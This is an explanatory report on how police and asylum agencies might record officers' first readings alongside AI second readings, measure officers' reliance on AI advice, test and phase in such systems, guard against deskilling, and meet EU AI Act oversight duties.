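Officers could give their first assessment of an incident aloud. Stanley suggests that they record a verbal account, that software transcribe and tidy it, and that the agency keep the audio. Speaking is usually quicker than typing, and an officer who speaks before watching the video or seeing any AI output can describe a smell of alcohol or a frightened manner that the camera missed.

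### Which field to rely on

A tribunal deciding how many times police arrested the applicant should start with the raw evidence, since all three readings are opinions about it. The first reading is the best source for how the caseworker interpreted the interviews on her own. In a police case, a first reading may be the only evidence of something that no recording captured.

The applicant's lawyer and the caseworker's supervisor need the final reading and the reason for it. They can also use the second reading to find lines the caseworker missed, but they should rely on those lines rather than on the AI's opinion of them. A colleague who takes over the file can work from the final reading and any open questions.

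Statisticians should use final readings to count what the agency decided, not what happened. If findings of contradiction rise sharply in the month the recorded model version changes, they have a reason to investigate.

Engineers should test a model on files where later evidence settled the question, or against answers from colleagues who saw neither the officer's reading nor the AI's. Settled files may be easier than the rest, so a good score on them could overstate the model's accuracy. For training, officers' first readings are safer labels than their final ones, although they still contain officers' errors and biases, as well as habits picked up from the AI on earlier files.

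Vendors may also learn from these records. Axon is building a way for Draft One to learn each agency's style and formatting preferences over time. Learning that an agency prefers short paragraphs is fairly harmless, but it would be much worse for the tool to learn that officers usually delete a suspect's explanation. A contract should therefore say which kinds of edit a vendor may learn from.

### Objections to keeping all five fields

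#### Disclosure in court

The defence may obtain anything an agency stores. In the United States, *Brady v. Maryland* requires prosecutors to give the defence any information in their possession that suggests the defendant may not be guilty. That could include a second reading that contradicts the officer. The Peace Officers Research Association of California, which opposed SB 524, argued that defence lawyers would exploit even a notice that AI was involved, and that agencies might mistake record-keeping errors for deliberate misconduct.

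Defence lawyers would probably quote second readings that help them. Sometimes they would be right to, and a defendant has a strong claim to see evidence that the officer may have misread his words. But in the earlier calculation, the officer was right in a third of her disagreements with the accurate system, so a court should treat a disagreement as a reason to check the cited lines, without assuming that the officer was wrong.

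Deleting the second reading also poses a risk to the prosecution. In Police1's *AI can write the police report. But who defends it in court?* (2026), Eric Atstupenas, a lawyer for police chiefs in Massachusetts, says agencies must be able to prove how a report was produced. An officer who can't explain where a sentence came from may lose credibility in later cases too.

#### Defensive writing

An officer who knows that lawyers will compare her two readings may make the first one vague, or choose "Can't tell yet" to avoid looking wrong. She may also refuse to change a mistaken reading because the change would be visible. Any of these habits would spoil the record, and no experiment has measured how common they would become.

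An agency could reduce the pressure by promising not to discipline anyone merely for changing a reading, but it can't promise how a court will treat the change. It also can't simply ban "Can't tell yet", because that is often the correct answer. It could require the officer to name the missing information when she chooses it, which takes some thought and gives her a question to ask.

Under SB 524, an AI draft doesn't count as the officer's statement. A similar rule would suit second readings but not first readings, which are the officer's own words and depend on that for their value as evidence.

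#### Privacy

Asylum files contain details that could endanger an applicant or his family if they leaked. Removing his name may not protect him, because someone who knows the family could recognise a man whom police took from a shop in March and from his mother's house in October. The software should keep one copy of the evidence and cite its line numbers in the readings, instead of copying the transcript into every field.

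The vendor's access to the data is a further risk. SB 524 forbids vendors from selling or sharing what police give them, but lets them access it to improve accuracy or refine the system. Axon (2025) says it indefinitely keeps de-identified insights from its analysis of officers' edits. An asylum agency could be stricter by requiring the vendor to keep nothing after returning its answer and storing the log itself.

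Deleting the earlier readings after a year or two would protect privacy further, but the file would no longer show where the final reading came from. California's rule for drafts avoids this by requiring that they be kept as long as the report. An agency could keep all five fields for the same period and limit who may open them.

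## Checking the arrangement in use

The five-field record lets an agency count how often its officers change their minds after seeing the AI's reading. Judging whether those changes are improvements is harder, because it requires knowing the right answer.

### Why the agreement rate says little

The easiest figure to collect is the share of final readings that match the AI's, but on its own it doesn't show whether officers rely on the AI too much. If the AI is right on 95% of files, an officer who catches all its mistakes agrees with it 95% of the time. An officer who barely opens the file could agree just as often with an AI that is right on only 60%.

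*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows that how often people follow an AI can be a poor guide to how accurate their decisions are. If the AI is right two-thirds of the time and people follow it two-thirds of the time, their accuracy could be anywhere from 33% to 100%, depending on whether they override it when it is right or when it is wrong.

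Recording first readings is of limited help. The table shows four officers who use the accurate system from the earlier arithmetic. Each officer disagrees with the AI on 300 of 1,000 statements. The AI is right on 200 of those and the officer on 100. Each officer switches to the AI's answer 163 times.

| How the officer switches | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Final agreement with the AI | Right final readings |
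|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only when the AI is right | 82% | 100% | 86% | 863 |
| At the rates measured among physicians | 64% | 65% | 86% | 793 |
| At random | 54% | 46% | 86% | 755 |
| Whenever the AI is wrong, and sometimes when it is right | 32% | 0% | 86% | 663 |

The officers have the same agreement rate and the same switch rate (54% of disagreements), but the best officer gets 200 more statements right than the worst. Only the two reliance rates reflect this difference.

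### What each measure needs

| Measure | Calculation | What the agency must have |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Final readings that match the AI's ÷ all files | Final readings |
| Switch rate | Switches to the AI's answer ÷ initial disagreements | First readings as well |
| Weight of advice | (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate) | Answers in numbers |
| Relative AI reliance | Switches to the AI's answer ÷ cases where only the AI was right | First readings and known answers |
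| Relative self-reliance | First readings kept ÷ cases where only the officer was right | First readings and known answers |

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance in much the same way as the switch rate. Its definition leaves out cases where the human and AI recommendations match, because nobody can tell which one the decision-maker followed.

Weight of advice suits forecasts better than findings because it requires numerical estimates, which a caseworker deciding whether there was one arrest or two doesn't give. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) warns that the measure becomes unstable when the advice is close to the first estimate. Someone who starts at 40%, sees advice of 42% and moves to 50% gets a weight of 5, although the advice may have had little to do with the change. The average also depends on whether researchers include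 people who don't change their estimates. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), an experiment on pension investments, the average was 0.41 with those people included and 0.51 without them.

Counting only full switches can miss some of the AI's influence. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), participants chose combinations of fluids and drugs from a grid. Some responded to the AI's advice by choosing a treatment next to the one it mentioned, which helped preserve the quality of their decisions when the advice was poor. A caseworker does something similar if she moves from "one arrest" to "can't tell yet" after seeing the AI's answer. An agency should count such moves separately, since they may be the best response available.

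The two reliance rates should also stay separate, because a combined score can rise simply when people follow a mostly accurate AI more often. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised a combined score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But they didn't clearly help people tell right advice from wrong. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them.

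In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations with examples raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations that listed features, but lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation.

An agency must also say what it is dividing by. Raees and Papangelis describe several definitions of over-reliance, which give very different results for the physician-like officer in the table:

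- She ends up wrong on 135 of the 200 statements the AI misreads, including 100 that she misread from the start. That gives 68%.
- She gives up 35 of the 100 right answers she had when the AI was wrong. That gives 35%.
- Those 35 mistakes are 12% of her 300 disagreements with the AI.

The 35% is the most useful figure for judging how she responds to wrong advice, because it leaves out mistakes she had already made.

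An agency without first readings could still estimate how often officers accept advice by using the method in *Beyond AI advice*. Suppose ten caseworkers read a file without the AI and six disagree with its answer. Ten others read the file with the AI's answer, and three disagree. Seeing the answer has apparently led half of those who would otherwise have disagreed to accept it. This method needs many readers per file and doesn't measure how any one officer responds to advice, so it is more practical for a study than for everyday monitoring.

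### How many files an agency needs

Suppose an agency expects a relative self-reliance of about 65% and wants to know it to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence. The standard formula is:

cases needed = 1.96² × 0.65 × 0.35 ÷ 0.10² ≈ 88

Those must all be cases in which only the officer was right. With the accurate system, that happens in 10% of files, so the agency needs about 880 files with known answers. Halving the margin to 5 points takes about 350 such cases, or 3,500 files.

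A panel of colleagues would only have to settle the disagreements, about 264 of the 880 files, because the calculation doesn't use files on which the two readings agree. The panel would still need the separate sample of agreements proposed earlier.

The formula treats every case as independent, but many of the cases may come from one stubborn officer. A common correction multiplies the number of cases by 1 + (cases per officer − 1) × the correlation between one officer's decisions. With ten relevant cases per officer and a correlation of 0.05, the number of cases rises from 88 to 128, and the number of files from 880 to about 1,280.

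Few agencies could produce figures this precise for each officer. A caseworker who handles 200 claims a year would have about 20 relevant cases, so her measured rate could differ widely from her true rate by chance. The agency should use these figures to judge the arrangement and avoid ranking its staff by them.

### Where known answers come from

#### Planted test cases

An agency can test the arrangement with written files whose answers it knows, or with staged interviews in which actors play people with a scripted history, such as two past arrests. The interviews also let officers ask follow-up questions.

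Invented cases tend to be too tidy. The person who writes them decides which clues point to the truth, so the cases may reward officers who share the writer's ideas about how honest people talk. In *Don’t Let AI Do the Policing*, Ogbonna, Jorgensen and colleagues report on a British workshop with people from policing, government, industry and universities. Participants wanted tests to use data from real police systems, because clean or synthetic data can hide errors that accents, distress or background noise would cause.

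Officers who recognise a test will also take more care than usual. Mixing planted files into the ordinary queue reduces this problem, provided officers know in general that some files are planted and the software keeps the results out of real decisions.

The agency can run the AI on planted files first and choose more of those it misreads, so that officers read fewer files overall. But, as with practice files, too many AI mistakes could make officers overly suspicious of the AI, which would make their relative self-reliance look better than it is in normal work.

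#### Blind panels

Colleagues who see neither the officer's reading nor the AI's can judge real files, with all their gaps and poor interpreting, but they may share the officer's assumptions. Suppose a panel settles the 300 disagreements with the accurate system and wrongly sides with the officer on 20 of the 200 that the AI read correctly. The agency now counts 120 cases in which only the officer was right, instead of 100. She kept her answer in about 72 of them, so her relative self-reliance appears to be 60% when it is really 65%, because the panel has counted as mistakes some of the good corrections she accepted.

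Ogbonna and colleagues recommend that prosecutors, defence and other lawyers, academics and people from affected communities help evaluate police systems. A mixed panel is less likely to share one office's suspicions. Its members may also disagree more often, and dropping the files they can't agree on would leave an easier set than officers face in practice.

#### Appeals

Appeals give the agency a check at no extra cost, but they cover only refusals, which is another form of the selective labels problem. Appeals also over-represent applicants who had a lawyer or the stamina to continue. A tribunal may hear evidence that the caseworker never had, so an overturned refusal doesn't prove that she misread the file. And if the tribunal saw the AI's reading and followed it, the agency can't use that decision to grade the AI.

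Planted cases are probably the best source for the reliance rates, and a panel can check whether real files give similar results. Appeals are more useful as a warning. If tribunals repeatedly overturn refusals in which the officer switched to the AI's answer, somebody should read those files closely.

### Introducing second readings in stages

Participants in the British workshop wanted police to define success from the beginning and to test language models on less sensitive cases, such as shoplifting, before moving to sexual offences. The advice is sensible, but it comes from discussion and a short hackathon, and nobody has tested it against other ways of introducing a system.

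#### Silent running

At first, the AI reads real files, but the deciding officers do not see its output. The agency learns how often the AI and the officers disagree and, where the correct answer is known, how often each is right. It also gets a baseline for the officers' accuracy before they can pick up habits from the AI.

Withholding the AI's assessment is ethically troubling if it reveals a mistake that would send a genuine refugee home. The agency could still hide the assessment from the caseworker but have a separate reviewer check disagreements between the AI and the caseworker before a refusal takes effect.

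#### A randomised trial

To learn how officers respond to advice, which silent running can't show, the agency should randomly assign files to be read with or without the AI's second reading. For both groups of files, officers should record a first reading and then reconsider it, so that the comparison separates the AI's contribution from the benefit of a second look.

An officer who learns something from the AI on one file may apply it to a later file handled without AI, which would shrink the measured difference between files with and without AI. Assigning whole teams to work either with or without AI avoids this, but it takes more officers.

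The smaller the gain in accuracy, the more files a trial needs to detect it. The accurate system raises final accuracy from 70% to 79.3%, and an agency needs about 340 files with known answers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise. The less accurate system raises accuracy to only 70.9%, which would take about 40,000 files per group to detect. Few agencies could run a trial that large, and a gain that small would hardly justify the extra work.

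#### Monitoring and withdrawal

After the trial, the agency should track both reliance rates over time and compare new officers with experienced ones. It should also compare groups of applicants, though collecting enough files takes longer for small groups. If 5% of applicants come from a particular country, the agency would need about 17,600 files to get 880 from that country. It can calculate switch rates by group without knowing the correct answers, so these can give an earlier warning of selective adherence. If the rates differ widely, a panel should read a sample of the files, because the AI may be more accurate for some groups than for others.

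Speed is a poor sign that the arrangement is working. Ogbonna and colleagues warn that officers who work faster may be accepting the AI's output uncritically, and that work may slow down at first while officers learn to check it.

An agency can more easily stick to its limits for withdrawing a system if it sets them before anyone has a reason to defend the system. One limit can come from the earlier arithmetic. The less accurate system corrects about 96 readings, and on 250 others the officer is right and the system is wrong. If officers keep fewer than about 62% of those 250 right answers, the system spoils more readings than it corrects. The accurate system has no such limit, because officers would gain 128 right answers from it and could lose at most 100. A limit for that system should concern the worst kind of mistake, such as switching from a correct finding that an applicant is credible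 to a wrong finding that he isn't.

Chance alone will sometimes push a figure past its limit. If each monthly check has a 5% risk of a false alarm, twelve independent checks have a 46% risk of at least one. After a first alarm, an agency could pause the display and send more files to the panel, then withdraw the system if the result holds. A new model version should restart the process with at least a period of silent running.

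### Loss of skill

Officers could handle every disagreement with the AI well and still become worse at judging evidence without it. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) distinguish over-reliance, a failure of judgment on a particular occasion, from overdependence, a pattern of letting AI replace one's own judgment and learning. Either can occur without the other. They worry less when people lose a narrow skill to a reliable tool, as people lost speed at mental arithmetic to calculators. Language models are less reliable, and they might displace the skills people need to check their output, such as critical reasoning.

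#### The colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025). Four Polish centres introduced software that flags possible growths during the examination. The researchers looked at colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI, and compared those from the three months before the software's introduction with those from the three months after.

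Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before AI arrived and in 22.4% of 648 examinations afterwards. That fall of six percentage points is large enough to matter to patients and is unlikely to be due to chance.

It is much less certain that AI caused the drop. The researchers didn't randomise the before-and-after comparison or use similar centres without AI as a control. The clinics also became busier, with 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, so tired or hurried doctors may have missed more. Even with AI, the detection rate in that period was only about 25%, lower than before AI was introduced. Lost skill could have lowered both later figures, but so could workload or a change in patients. Three months also seems a short time for doctors who had done thousands of examinations to lose an ability.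 They may instead have paid less attention when the software was off.

#### Later evidence

A later experiment tested how AI help affects learning a skill, which matters for new caseworkers. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin, working with the AI company Anthropic, randomly assigned 52 mostly junior programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library with or without AI help. On a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. Random assignment makes the causal claim stronger than in the colonoscopy study. But the programmers could use AI while doing the task, whereas an officer who uses a second opinion properly has already judged the evidence herself. The quiz also came soon after the task, so we can't tell from it what months of use would do.

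#### Working without the AI

First readings give an agency an unusual continuing record of how well officers do unaided. If their accuracy falls over the years, something is wrong. Detecting a fall from 70% to 64%, about the size of the drop in Poland, takes roughly 960 files with known answers in each period compared.

An officer may put less effort into a first reading when she expects the AI to catch her mistakes. Ogbonna and colleagues recommend that police periodically do tasks without a language model. An agency could announce AI-free weeks, so officers know the AI won't catch their mistakes. It could also withhold the AI's second reading from a random tenth of files and tell the officer only after she has locked her first reading. If she does well in the announced weeks but poorly on the randomly chosen files, she probably still has the skill but has stopped using it. If she does poorly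 on both, that suggests she needs practice with feedback.

No study has established how often officers need to work alone to maintain their skills. Applicants also lose any benefit the AI brings when it is withheld, so the agency should withhold it only as often as the measurements require.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act makes this kind of checking partly a legal matter. It places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, which it lists by use in Annex III. The list includes systems intended to:

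- help police or prosecutors evaluate the reliability of evidence, assess someone's risk of offending or becoming a victim, or profile people during an investigation
- help authorities examine applications for asylum, visas or residence permits, including the reliability of the evidence
- help judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case
- act as lie detectors for police or migration authorities

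A second reading of a witness interview fits the first description, and a second reading of an asylum interview closely fits the second. A system for workplace safety inspectors isn't obviously on the list, unless the inspectors are investigating crimes.

The exemption in Article 6(3) looks like a poor fit for AI second opinions. It can cover a system that improves the result of a completed human activity, and the officer does complete a first reading before the AI's appears. But the consultancy Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* notes that the exemption has strict conditions and doesn't cover profiling or arrangements that materially influence high-risk decisions, and a second reading exists to influence the officer's finding. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, keeping a human in charge doesn't take a system out of the high-risk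 category either, because the Commission's draft guidelines treat human involvement as a requirement for high-risk systems.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to supply a high-risk system in a form that lets the people overseeing it understand its limits, interpret its output and override it. Those people must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on output automatically, which the Act calls automation bias.

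Awareness is a weak requirement, since wrong advice misled even the AI-trained physicians in Pakistan. Article 14 sets no limit on over-reliance and doesn't require an agency to measure either reliance rate. In *Automation bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the Act focuses on providers and so doesn't adequately address the design and working conditions that cause automation bias. A provider that puts a warning on the screen still can't stop an agency from giving caseworkers too little time to read the transcript. Article 26 does give agencies some responsibility, by requiring them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

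For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a distance, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. But the rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, so it may be missing where a false match does the most harm.

These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved their start date for the uses listed in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. An agency in the EU that starts silent running now could have trial results before then. British agencies such as the Home Office, being outside the EU, would have to set comparable rules for themselves.
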